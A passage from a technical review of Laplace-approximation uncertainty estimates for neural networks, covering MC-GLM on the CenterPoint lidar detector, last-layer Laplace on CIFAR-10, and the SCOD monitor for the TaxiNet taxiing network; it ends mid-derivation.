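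The team, most of them at a Huawei research centre in Munich, wanted an uncertainty estimate for every detected object without changing the detector, because a carmaker cannot simply retrain a detector it has tuned and tested for safety. Laplace approximations suit this because they start from trained weights. MC-GLM solves the speed problem, but it is much less clear whether its scores are useful, because the published figures imply that it flags accurate boxes almost as often as inaccurate ones.

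### What the detector outputs

The detector is CenterPoint, from *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020). It is designed for lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to its surroundings. A large backbone network turns the laser points into a map of features seen from above, and small networks called heads take this map as input. One head produces a heatmap whose peaks mark the centres of objects, and the others give the properties of a box at every position on the map. The software looks up the properties at each peak. Most of the computation happens in the backbone.

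Zhang and colleagues describe each box with nine numbers: three for position, three for size, one for heading and two for velocity. They tested on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, where CenterPoint detected an average of 97.3 boxes per scan. It therefore outputs about 876 numbers per scan, compared with ten per image for a ten-class classifier.

### Why each number needs its own backward pass

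Linearised Laplace needs the Jacobian J of every scan, and each backward pass computes only the row for one output. One backward pass on the sum of the 876 outputs gives only the sum of the rows, from which the individual rows cannot be recovered. With m boxes, the standard method needs 9m backward passes.

A compact curvature format does not change this count. With KFAC, whose two matrices for each layer they call Q and H, Zhang and colleagues give the variance of output j as

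c_j = Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ Q_ℓ⁻¹ a_ℓᵀ)(g_ℓ H_ℓ⁻¹ g_ℓᵀ),

summed over the layers ℓ. Here a_ℓ is the input to the layer, which the forward pass provides, and g_ℓ is the gradient of output j at the layer's output. The matrix products are small, but g_ℓ is different for every output and takes a backward pass to compute.

The running time also depends on the scene. A quiet road with five boxes needs 45 backward passes, while a crowded junction with 200 boxes needs 1,800, so the method is slowest in the scenes that require the most attention from a driver.

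### The measured times

| Method | Runs of the network per scan | Time | Estimated forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 forward | 525 ms | 10 |
| Linearised Laplace | 1 forward, about 876 backward | 10,636 ms | about 200 |
| MC-GLM | 11 forward | 542 ms | about 10 |

The last column is an estimate because Zhang and colleagues do not report the time for a single forward pass. Their dropout figure works out to about 52 milliseconds per pass, and their MC-GLM figure to about 49. Yin and colleagues reported 16 scans per second on nuScenes, or 62 milliseconds per scan, including tracking. Zhang and colleagues do not name their hardware, and it probably differed from Yin and colleagues', but the figures are close enough to support a ratio of about 200.

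If each backward pass had taken the expected time of two forward passes, all 876 would have taken around 90 seconds. The measured time works out at 12 milliseconds per backward pass, about a quarter of a forward pass. This is probably because the curvature covered only the box heads, so the backward passes didn't need gradients for the backbone's weights and could stop before reaching that part of the network, which takes the most compute. Extending linearised Laplace to the whole detector would probably bring the time closer to 90 seconds.

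Even the faster methods are slow for driving. The nuScenes lidar completes 20 scans per second, while MC-GLM takes 542 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.5 metres. In 10.6 seconds the car travels almost 150 metres. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) listed dropout with ten passes at two to three frames per second and called that speed challenging for use on the road, and dropout on CenterPoint runs at just under two frames per second.

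MC-GLM is easy to speed up, at least when the curvature covers only the heads. The backbone's weights are then fixed, so its feature map is the same in all 11 runs and can be computed once. The measured time suggests that the code ran the full network each time. If a forward pass through the heads takes half as long as a backward pass, or 6 milliseconds, ten extra passes would add only 60 milliseconds, bringing the total down to about 110. Hofstätter's driving detector used the same shortcut for dropout.

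### How MC-GLM avoids the backward passes

MC-GLM (Monte-Carlo generalized linearized model) estimates the output variance by sampling. If η is a random Gaussian change to the weights with covariance Σ, then Jη has covariance JΣJᵀ, which is the covariance linearised Laplace needs. In the earlier two-weight example, where the Jacobian (2, 0.1) gave an output variance of 0.05, the random number 2η₁ + 0.1η₂ has that same variance. MC-GLM therefore draws many values of η and measures the spread of Jη, which doesn't require computing any row of J.

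For each scan, the method first runs the detector with its trained weights θ₀ and keeps the resulting boxes, f(x, θ₀). It then draws a direction η from the Laplace Gaussian. With KFAC this means filling a matrix the shape of each layer's weights with standard normal numbers and multiplying it on both sides by factors derived from Q and H. Next it moves the weights a tiny step ε along η, runs the detector again and computes

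(f(x, θ₀ + εη) − f(x, θ₀)) / ε ≈ Jη.

This is a finite difference, which estimates a slope from two nearby points. One such run measures the effect of one change in the weights on all 876 numbers, whereas a backward pass gives the slope of only one number with respect to every weight. MC-GLM repeats this for k directions and computes a 9 × 9 covariance for each box from the k results. The sum of the covariance's diagonal entries is the box's uncertainty score. Zhang and colleagues used k = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁷.

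The method takes k + 1 forward passes regardless of how many boxes the scan contains, but its variance estimates have sampling error. A variance estimated from ten Gaussian draws has a standard error of about 47%, however many outputs there are. Using 20 or 30 directions instead of ten barely changed the published quality figures.

With ε = 1, the weights would move by the full draw, as in sampled Laplace. A tiny ε keeps the weights close to θ₀, where the network is nearly linear, and dividing by ε restores the scale. The method also keeps the original detector's boxes, whereas dropout replaces them with an average over its passes. Zhang and colleagues consider this a drawback of dropout, though an engineer could keep the original boxes and use only the spread of the dropout passes.

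### Exact Jacobian-vector products

A finite difference approximates the Jacobian-vector product Jη. Forward-mode differentiation computes it exactly and doesn't require choosing ε. Each layer passes on its usual output and the derivative of that output along η, so one forward pass produces both f(x, θ₀) and Jη.

According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, one such run takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating the function alone, including the evaluation itself. Once the network has been linearised at an input, each further direction takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Memory use doesn't grow with the depth of the network, because no intermediate values have to be stored for a backward pass.

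In the documentation's example with a toy function, 128 Jacobian-vector products took 80 milliseconds in a loop and 1.3 milliseconds as a batch. For vector-Jacobian products, which backpropagation computes, the times were 70 and 3.5 milliseconds. If Zhang and colleagues ran their 876 backward passes in a loop, batching might cut the 10.6 seconds considerably, though a large detector leaves less of the chip idle than a toy function does, and a big batch needs more memory.

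The idea behind MC-GLM predates the name. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* that exact prediction needs one backward pass per output, while sampling needs only k Jacobian-vector products. They applied this to a network that reconstructs tomographic images with 251,000 pixels, where one backward pass per pixel would be impractical. To avoid storing Σ, they computed each direction by minimising a quadratic loss that includes random noise and is constructed so that its minimiser is a draw from the Laplace Gaussian. This takes a lot of offline computation, but the same directions can be reused for every later input. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) reports that, for classification, far fewer samples than classes are enough.

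Large outputs can also be handled without sampling. Neural operators are networks that predict whole physical fields, such as the flow of a fluid at every point of a grid. *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (2024) treats only the weights of the last block as uncertain and derives by hand how the output depends on them. Because the final layer acts on each grid point separately, computing the variances takes much less time and memory than in a standard implementation.

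### Does the score find the bad boxes?

To judge quality, Zhang and colleagues sorted the boxes into four groups by whether each box was uncertain and whether it was inaccurate. A box counts as uncertain if its score is above the average for the whole validation set, and as inaccurate if its error is above a limit. They measured error both by the distance between the predicted and true values and by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The table gives the results for distance, where the limit is the average error.

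| Measure | Dropout | Linearised Laplace | MC-GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain boxes that are accurate, P(A\|C) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Inaccurate boxes that are uncertain, P(U\|I) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Boxes either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, AvU | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

With overlap, P(U|I) was 0.09 for dropout, 0.14 for linearised Laplace and again 0.40 for MC-GLM. Zhang and colleagues present the 0.40 as a clear advantage. This is odd because MC-GLM approximates linearised Laplace and, if it works as intended, should reproduce that method's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

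P(U|I) needs to be compared with the share of accurate boxes that count as uncertain, because a detector that called every box uncertain would score 1. Zhang and colleagues do not report that share, but their three measures determine it. For MC-GLM, the measures imply that about 53 of every 1,000 boxes are inaccurate and that 21 of these count as uncertain, as do about 348 of the 947 accurate boxes. MC-GLM therefore flags 40% of the inaccurate boxes and 37% of the accurate ones, which is barely better than flagging boxes at random.

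The same calculation for the other versions gives these approximate shares:

| Version | Inaccurate boxes flagged | Accurate boxes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 10% | 6% |
| Linearised Laplace | 10% | 31% |
| MC-GLM, ε = 1 | 8% | 5% |
| MC-GLM, ε = 10⁻³ | 1% | under 1% |
| MC-GLM, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 40% | 37% |
| MC-GLM, ε = 10⁻⁷, curvature of the whole network | 34% | 25% |

Linearised Laplace does worse than chance here, because the boxes it flags are accurate more often than the rest. Dropout misses 90% of the inaccurate boxes, but the boxes it flags are more likely to be inaccurate than the rest. These comparisons depend on where the average score falls. Zhang and colleagues also converted the scores to quantiles of a fitted gamma distribution and compared the methods over a range of thresholds, and found MC-GLM ahead on P(A|C) and P(U|I). This comparison is fairer if the gamma distribution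 fits every method's scores equally well. An AUROC would depend on neither the threshold nor the gamma fit, but they do not report one.

### The step size

A sound finite-difference estimate should stabilize as ε shrinks, but P(U|I) fell from 0.08 at ε = 1 to 0.01 at ε = 10⁻³, then jumped to 0.40 at ε = 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump to a better approximation of the derivative, since the network is closer to linear over a smaller step. They do not discuss rounding error, which grows as the step shrinks.

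Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so the position of a box 40 metres away can only change in increments of 3.8 micrometres. Dividing by 10⁻⁷ turns the smallest possible change into 38 metres. If the true value of Jη is half a metre, the step should move the box by only 0.05 micrometres, so the computed result will be either zero or at least 38 metres. Small weights have the same problem. Near 0.05, neighbouring numbers are 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 to a weight leaves it unchanged.

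If the scores were mostly rounding noise, they would flag accurate and inaccurate boxes at similar rates, as MC-GLM does. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and it fails if the code used double precision. It also doesn't fully explain why the scores carry some information at the same step size when the curvature covers the whole network. Part of that information could come from rounding too, because rounding is coarser for distant boxes, which tend to be less accurate.

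Rounding can't explain the result at 10⁻³, where it would add only about 4 millimetres to a box 40 metres away. Almost no box exceeded the average score at this step size, which suggests that a few enormous scores had pulled the average up. This could happen if a small change in the weights reorders the detections. The code might then subtract one car's position from another's, and dividing a 20-metre gap by 10⁻³ gives 20 kilometres. Reading every run's outputs at the peaks of the original heatmap would prevent this.

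The linearised Laplace baseline may not have computed JΣJᵀ exactly either. The published formula for c_j is exact for a fully connected layer, where the gradient is a single product of a and g. CenterPoint's heads consist of convolutions, which use the same weights at many positions, so the gradient is a sum of such products and the formula needs cross terms. The published formula omits these terms, so the baseline was inexact if the code followed it.

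Exact Jacobian-vector products would resolve most of these issues, because they have no step size. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) found that, when fitting linearised networks, forward-mode differentiation, which computes these products exactly, was more numerically stable than finite differences but slightly slower. A car's safety monitor should use forward-mode differentiation, because stability matters more there than a slight gain in speed.

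### Storing the curvature

The CenterPoint detector takes up 35 MB. The KFAC matrices take up 173 MB for the heads, 497 MB for the heads and neck (the layers between backbone and heads), and 651 MB for the whole network, almost 19 times the size of the detector.

KFAC normally saves memory, but for some layers it needs far more memory than the weights do. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels takes 576 inputs at each position, so its input matrix Q has 576², or about 332,000, entries. If the layer has only two outputs, as a velocity head does, it has 1,152 weights, and Q has almost 300 times as many entries.

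MC-GLM as published draws new directions for every scan, but engineers could draw ten in advance and reuse them, as Antorán and colleagues do. The car would then need to store only the directions, not these matrices. Ten directions take at most ten times the memory of the weights they cover, which is 350 MB for the whole detector and much less for the heads.

Zhang and colleagues see diminishing returns from going beyond the heads, since the share of inaccurate boxes flagged, P(U|I), fell from 40% to 34% when they included the whole network. But the share of accurate boxes flagged fell further, from 37% to 25%, so the whole-network version separates good boxes from bad ones better than any other version of MC-GLM at that step size. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that 10% of the training data is enough to estimate the curvature. But by the same calculation, the version using 10% flagged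 39% of inaccurate and 37% of accurate boxes, which removes most of the benefit. With 5% of the data, the shares were 35% and 31%, so the effect of the sample size is erratic.

### Earlier Laplace detectors and the phrase "closed form"

Other researchers had already combined Laplace approximations with object detection. Gui, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Approximation with Diagonalized Hessian for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, used a diagonal curvature matrix with linearised prediction on driving scenes and called the method real-time. Zhang and colleagues object that a 2022 paper by Gui and others, which also uses a diagonal matrix, needs several backward passes for every box. A diagonal matrix makes multiplying by Σ trivial, but each output still needs its row of the Jacobian, which takes a backward pass. Both descriptions could be fair, because a flat box in a camera image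 has only four coordinates. A picture with five objects therefore needs 20 backward passes, compared with 876 for an average nuScenes scan.

In *Laplace Approximation Based Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in 3D Object Detection*, Yun and Liu (2023) adapted the method to 3D detectors on KITTI, another driving dataset, and found its uncertainty estimates better than those of dropout and deep ensembles. The poor Laplace scores on CenterPoint may therefore be due more to the implementation, or to the restriction to the heads, than to the Laplace approximation itself.

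Gillis and Trappenberg call full-network linearised Laplace "closed-form" because a formula gives the answer without random sampling, but the terms in that formula can still be slow to compute. On CenterPoint, the closed-form method took about 20 times as long as either of the sampling methods. Gillis and Trappenberg do not rate the runtime of the full-network version, but they list last-layer Laplace as taking as long as one ordinary prediction. Assuming the same for the version on CenterPoint would underestimate its runtime by a factor of about 200.

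The number of uncertain layers matters as much as the number of outputs. Zhang and colleagues describe the box heads as the final layer, but in Yin and colleagues' design each head has two convolutions of its own, after one that all the heads share. If only the last convolution in each head were uncertain, the head's output would be linear in the uncertain weights, and its Jacobian would consist of features that the forward pass has already computed. The 876 backward passes would then be unnecessary.

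## CIFAR-10 classifiers: Laplace on the last layer only

Restricting a Laplace approximation to the final linear layer avoids the backward passes that made the driving detector take 10.6 seconds per scan. Computing the uncertainty then takes a tiny fraction of the time of a forward pass. Daxberger and colleagues made this last-layer version the default in their 2021 software library, and later studies have mostly started from it. Their timings are the strongest evidence that a Laplace approximation can be fast, but in the same experiments the last-layer version hardly improved the detection of unfamiliar images.

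The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network was WideResNet-16-4, a convolutional classifier with about 2.7 million weights.

### Why the last layer needs no backward pass

The last layer receives a feature vector φ and computes the logits z = Wφ + b. Written out, the logit for class i is

z_i = Σ_j W_ij φ_j + b_i.

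The derivative of the logit for class i with respect to W_ij is φ_j, and its derivative with respect to any other class's weights is zero. Each row of the Jacobian is therefore a copy of φ padded with zeros. The forward pass has already computed φ, so the Jacobian requires no backpropagation. The same holds for the offset b if the code appends a 1 to φ and treats b as an extra column of W.

The output covariance JΣJᵀ also becomes much simpler. With KFAC, the covariance of two last-layer weights is a product,

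Cov(W_ij, W_kl) = U_ik V_jl,

where V and U are the inverses of the layer's two KFAC matrices. V has one row per feature and U has one row per class. Summing over the features gives

Cov(z) = (φᵀVφ) U.

The input affects this covariance only through the number q = φᵀVφ. Suppose there are two features and V is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1, because the training images determined the weights on the first feature much more precisely. An image with features (3, 0.1) has q = 0.1, and an image with features (0.1, 3) has q = 9, so the second image's logits have 90 times the variance.

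The number q is closely related to the Mahalanobis score. Apart from the prior's contribution, V is proportional to the inverse of the average of φφᵀ over the training images, so q also measures features relative to their normal spread. But it measures them from the origin rather than from the nearest class centre, as the Mahalanobis score does.

WideResNet-16-4 has 256 features, so computing q takes about 66,000 multiplications. A forward pass takes roughly 390 million, estimated from the layer sizes. There is also no linearisation error, because the logits are linear in the last-layer weights.

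The offline work also takes little time. In *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 71.5 minutes and then computed the curvature in about 29 seconds, the time of one backward pass over the training data.

### The probit approximation

The covariance describes uncertainty in the logits, but users need probabilities. With two classes, the average probability is the integral of the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) over a Gaussian logit with mean μ and variance s². This integral has no closed form, so MacKay's moderation formula, now better known as the probit approximation, replaces the sigmoid with a curve of nearly the same shape for which the integral can be solved.

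That curve is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Stretched to Φ(√(π/8) z), it has the same slope as the sigmoid at zero. Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below t, so averaging Φ over a Gaussian z gives the chance that one Gaussian number falls below another. The difference between two independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian as well, and the average works out exactly as Φ(μ / √(8/π + s²)). Turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives

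p ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, point out that the last step is optional, since computers can evaluate Φ directly, but that including it makes the result more accurate in practice.

For example, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 when the variance is zero. With a variance of 10, the square root is 2.22, so the logit shrinks to 0.90 and the probability falls to about 0.71. More variance moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same.

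With more than two classes, the library divides each logit by its own factor √(1 + πs_k²/8) and applies softmax, ignoring correlations between logits. Under KFAC, s_k² is q times the k-th diagonal entry of U. If those entries are similar, all the logits of an image shrink by about the same factor, which amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image.

This fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. As an input is scaled up, its features eventually grow in proportion, so the logit and its standard deviation grow together. If the logit of 2 with variance 10 becomes a logit of 20 with variance 1,000, the plain network's confidence rises from 88% to almost 100%, but the probit result rises only from 71% to 73% and stays there with further scaling. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kristiadi and others for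 the theory behind this effect, which, like Hein and colleagues' theorem, matters less for photographs.

### Measured times and detection quality

Daxberger and colleagues compared two last-layer Laplace versions with several methods that run the network repeatedly. The default version approximates the last layer's curvature matrix with KFAC. The other stores the full matrix, computed as an empirical Fisher matrix from the gradients for the actual training labels. Variational training learns a mean and a variance for every weight and draws weights at prediction time. SWAG fits a Gaussian to 40 snapshots of the weights from extra training, then runs the network with 30 sets of weights drawn from that Gaussian.

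The table gives prediction times as multiples of the plain network's. It averages confidence and AUROC over three sets of unfamiliar images: house numbers (SVHN), indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN), and photographs from the related CIFAR-100.

| Method | Prediction time | Memory | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 11 MB | 76% | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | about 1 | 12 MB | 69% | 0.922 |
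| Last-layer Laplace, full matrix | about 1 | not reported | 56% | 0.924 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2 to 5 | 55 MB | 65% | 0.940 |
| Variational training | 2 to 5 | 22 MB | 59% | 0.887 |
| SWAG, 30 samples | over 10 | 440 MB | 68% | 0.913 |

Drawing random logits instead of using the probit formula made prediction take only about 20% longer, because it needs no extra forward passes.

The full-matrix version is just as fast as the KFAC version but needs more memory. The last layer has 2,570 weights including biases, so its curvature matrix has 6.6 million entries, which take up 26 MB at four bytes each. The matrix is more than twice the size of the network, and it becomes unmanageable with a thousand classes.

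Last-layer Laplace adds little computation, but it improves detection only slightly. AUROC rose by 0.001 with KFAC and 0.003 with the full matrix, while the reported error on each figure is 0.005. The ensemble raised AUROC by 0.019. Its largest gain was on house numbers, where it raised AUROC from 0.918 to 0.954, while the default Laplace version reached 0.920. Variational training and SWAG both did worse than the plain network, despite using more computation.

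Daxberger and colleagues also compare their method favourably with Monte Carlo dropout, citing an AUROC of 0.919 on house numbers for last-layer Laplace and a score of 0.819 for dropout taken from another study. But their plain network already scored 0.918 on the same task, so nearly all of the difference must come from the network and its training.

AUROC understates how useful the drop in confidence is. A system that rejects images below a fixed confidence, say 60%, will reject more of the unfamiliar ones if average confidence on them falls from 76% to 56%, though it will also reject more of the familiar ones. On five datasets with realistic shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new customers, last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the plain networks. It was about as well calibrated as ensembles and ordinary temperature scaling, which adds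 nothing to the run time.

A later paper, *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023), found that last-layer Laplace with KFAC detected unfamiliar images no better than plain softmax confidence. It used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a benchmark that separates unfamiliar images into "near" ones, with content similar to the training data, and "far" ones. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.880 on near images and 0.907 on far ones.

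Replacing the curvature with an identity matrix raised AUROC to 0.900 and 0.925. With that change, q is proportional to the squared length of the feature vector, and the training data affect only the overall scale of the variance. So the KFAC curvature, which is supposed to carry information about the training data, made detection worse here. An empirical Fisher matrix did nearly as well as the identity matrix, at 0.895 and 0.921, so the type of curvature matters. Daxberger and colleagues had also found empirical Fisher matrices better for OOD detection.

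Zhdanov and colleagues attribute the problem to networks that separate the classes very cleanly, where a few directions dominate the curvature. Training methods that favour a flatter loss improved standard Laplace on such data. But the identity version does not always help. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, plain softmax confidence did better than every Laplace version they tried.

### Why some papers call logit sampling expensive

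Hobbhahn and colleagues describe logit sampling as time-consuming, and their measurements look very different from Daxberger and colleagues' 20%. On their ResNet-18, drawing 1,000 logit vectors per image took 95% of total prediction time, and drawing ten took 21%. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the same step on other networks in 2025 and found much smaller shares. The table gives the share of prediction time spent turning uncertain logits into probabilities. The first row is from Hobbhahn and colleagues' 2020 study and the other two are from the 2025 study, with 128 images per batch.

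| Network | Classes | Closed formula | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 3% | 21% | 66% | 95% |
| ResNet-26 | 10 | 2% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

The first two rows describe nearly the same calculation, so the gap probably comes from the code. In the 2020 study, the forward pass over the test set took 0.45 seconds, and sampling took 0.12, 0.87 and 8.18 seconds for 10, 100 and 1,000 samples. The sampling time grew almost in proportion to the number of samples, as it would if the program drew them in a loop. Yet 1,000 samples of ten logits for 10,000 images require only 100 million random numbers, and a modern GPU can generate billions per second. On the ResNet-26, the time barely changed between 10 and 1,000 samples, which suggests that the GPU drew them all at once and most of the time went into starting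 the operation.

The same sampling step takes a smaller share of prediction time in a larger network. A ResNet-50 needs far more computation per image than a small CIFAR-10 network, and 1,000 samples took between 6% and 8% of its prediction time at batch sizes from 1 to 256. Mucsányi and colleagues expect a larger share on embedded systems, which run much smaller models.

Few applications need 1,000 samples. Hobbhahn and colleagues used that many to reproduce the whole distribution of the probabilities. For the average probability alone, the standard error with S samples is at most 0.5/√S, or 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with 100. Some measures of quality barely change even with the larger error. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, for one of their ImageNet models. It was 0.0165 with ten samples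 and 0.0153 with either 100 or 1,000.

### Closed formulas that replace sampling

The probit approximation gives only an average probability for each class. The Laplace Bridge, the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, gives a whole distribution without sampling. It converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter α_k per class. For K classes with logit means μ_k and variances s_k², the formula is

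α_k = (1/s_k²) (1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_k}/K²) Σ_l e^{−μ_l}).

For example, the parameters (2, 2, 6) and (11, 11, 51) both make the probabilities 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7 the most likely, but the second is much more tightly concentrated around them. Hobbhahn and colleagues used this information on ImageNet to return several labels when the leading classes overlap, such as "notebook" and "laptop". The lists had 1.7 labels on average and contained the correct one 79.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the single best label, though some improvement is inevitable with a longer list.

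They report that the bridge is about 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples, but that figure covers only the final step. By their timings, the whole prediction, including the forward pass, is about 19 times faster than with 1,000 samples and 1.2 times faster than with ten.

The formula also loses the image-specific part of the uncertainty when combined with KFAC. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α values. Doubling every variance halves every α and leaves these averages unchanged. Since q multiplies all the variances equally, it has no effect on the averages. The published results fit this. On house numbers, sampling from the KFAC Gaussian lowered average confidence to 48%, while the bridge left it at 65%. The effect on AUROC was small, at 0.939 for sampling and 0.934 for the bridge. A later version of the formula first rescales the logits by their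 total variance, which makes the averages depend on q again, but Mucsányi and colleagues still report that the bridge does much worse than sampling.

Their own solution is to replace the softmax. Each class gets a separate sigmoid, and dividing by the sum turns the results into probabilities. The two-class probit formula then applies to each class:

p_k ≈ σ(μ_k / √(1 + πs_k²/8)) / Σ_l σ(μ_l / √(1 + πs_l²/8)).

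On ImageNet, this formula had a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 samples from the same model, but the network has to be trained with the new output function. Mucsányi and colleagues trained a published ResNet-50 for another 50 passes through ImageNet. This loses the main convenience of a Laplace approximation, which is that it works on a finished network. An engineer with a GPU would be unlikely to do this to save 8% of the prediction time, but might do it for the better calibration.

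### Early-exit networks

Small overheads matter more in a network that is designed to stop early. An early-exit network has several classifiers along its depth and stops at the first one that is confident enough, so only hard images go through all the layers. Overconfidence makes the network stop too soon on hard images. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to every classifier and draws 50 logit samples at each.

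A straightforward implementation would lose much of the saving. Drawing correlated logits requires the Cholesky factor of their covariance, a triangular matrix that turns independent random numbers into correlated ones. Computing it takes about c³/3 operations for c classes, and each sample takes another 2c². With 1,000 classes and 50 samples, the total is 435 million operations per exit. The smallest ImageNet network that Meronen and colleagues used needs about 680 million to reach its first exit, counting multiplications and additions separately.

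The KFAC formula avoids nearly all of this work. Because the covariance is q times a fixed matrix U, its Cholesky factor is √q times the factor L of U, which the program can compute before deployment. It can also draw the random vectors g in advance and store the products Lg. A logit sample for a new image is then

z = Wφ + √q (Lg),

which takes one multiplication and one addition per class. The 50 samples need 100,000 operations. Computing q adds about 2 million if there are 1,000 features, so the total is roughly 0.3% of the work up to the first exit. The trick depends on folding the offsets into W, as described earlier. A separate covariance for the offsets would have to be added to qU, and the program would need a new Cholesky factor for every image.

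The benefit of the Laplace step is less clear than the time it adds. On CIFAR-100, the smallest network had a calibration error of 0.182. Laplace with a tuned temperature reduced this to 0.073, but tuning the temperature alone reduced it to 0.079. For the largest network, tuning the temperature alone gave a lower error than Laplace, 0.059 compared with 0.075. Neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

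Meronen and colleagues gained more accuracy from averaging the predictions of all the exits an image had passed than from Laplace, and averaging takes almost no extra computation. Averaging raised the accuracy of the largest network from 75.4% to 76.3%, and adding Laplace left it at 76.3%.

On ImageNet, Laplace did lower the largest network's calibration error, from 0.050 to 0.019. Temperature tuning did not help, because the best temperature in the search was 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The search tried only ten temperatures, and the closest to 1 were 0.7 and 1.3, so a finer search might have closed part of the gap.

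### What the last layer leaves out

Last-layer Laplace treats the features as certain, so, like feature-distance scores, it can't distinguish a bird from a cat with the same feature vector. Both get the same logits and the same q. A deep ensemble can detect such cases because its members have different features and may make different predictions for the bird, which is a plausible reason for its higher AUROC.

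The quadratic form q can also understate uncertainty. It grows with the norm of the feature vector, so an unfamiliar image that activates few features has a small q and a low logit variance, even though those features provide little evidence for any class.

Making more layers uncertain does not automatically solve this. When Daxberger and colleagues applied Laplace to already trained image classifiers, the last-layer version usually did better than a version covering all the weights, which fitted the data less well. In the driving detector, however, extending the curvature from the heads to the whole network made MC-GLM better at separating good boxes from bad ones. Both used approximate curvature, so neither result shows how much the uncertainty in earlier layers would help if a method could represent it accurately.

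The library also offers subnetwork Laplace, a compromise that keeps the full covariance matrix for a small set of weights from anywhere in the network, ideally those with the largest variances. This matrix is small enough to store, but if the set includes weights from earlier layers, the features no longer give the whole Jacobian. The usual implementation then needs one backward pass per output again, or ten for a CIFAR-10 image.

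## Small perception networks: detecting unfamiliar inputs with low-rank curvature

Running one backward pass per output is practical when a network has only one or two outputs. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduced SCOD, a monitor designed to run alongside such networks in real time. One test case was TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images. SCOD took 18 milliseconds per image and detected unfamiliar conditions almost perfectly. A sampled Laplace approximation detected them equally well but took 107 milliseconds.

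This older result was timed on an Nvidia RTX 2070, a consumer graphics card. Researchers still use TaxiNet as a test case, for example in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), but uncertainty research in robotics has largely moved to networks with dozens or hundreds of outputs.

TaxiNet takes a colour image from a wing-mounted camera and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading relative to the runway. It has 11.2 million weights, nearly all in a ResNet-18 image network. Sharma and colleagues trained it on simulated images of clear mornings, then tested the monitor on images of cloudy weather and of afternoons and evenings, when the shadows differ. TaxiNet has no built-in confidence score because it does not output probabilities.

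### What the score measures

The SCOD score estimates how much a prediction would change if the weights moved in ways that the training data leave open. For a small weight change δ, the change in the predicted distribution is approximately proportional to δᵀF(x)δ, where

F(x) = J(x)ᵀ Λ(x) J(x)

is the Fisher information matrix for the single input x. Λ(x) is a small d × d matrix, which for ordinary regression is the identity. SCOD averages this change over a Laplace Gaussian with covariance

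Σ = (M F̄ + I/ε²)⁻¹,

where F̄ is the average Fisher matrix over the M training examples and ε² is the prior variance of each weight. The result is

Unc(x) = trace(F(x) Σ).

For regression, this is the sum of the output variances in linearised Laplace, the trace of J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ.

In classification, Λ(x) also depends on the predicted probabilities. For a classifier with one logit, Λ(x) = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Overconfidence on an unfamiliar input therefore lowers the score. Sharma and colleagues note that SCOD does not use the network's output uncertainty directly, but that uncertainty still affects the score through Λ(x).

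### From the full matrix to k eigenvectors

For TaxiNet, Σ would have about 10¹⁴ entries. SCOD avoids building it by writing F(x) as B(x)B(x)ᵀ, where B(x) has one column per output. In regression, the columns are simply the gradients of the outputs. If F̄ has eigenvectors u_j with eigenvalues λ_j, a standard matrix identity turns the score into

Unc(x) ≈ ε² ‖B(x)‖² − ε² Σⱼ [λ_j / (λ_j + 1/(Mε²))] ‖u_jᵀB(x)‖²,

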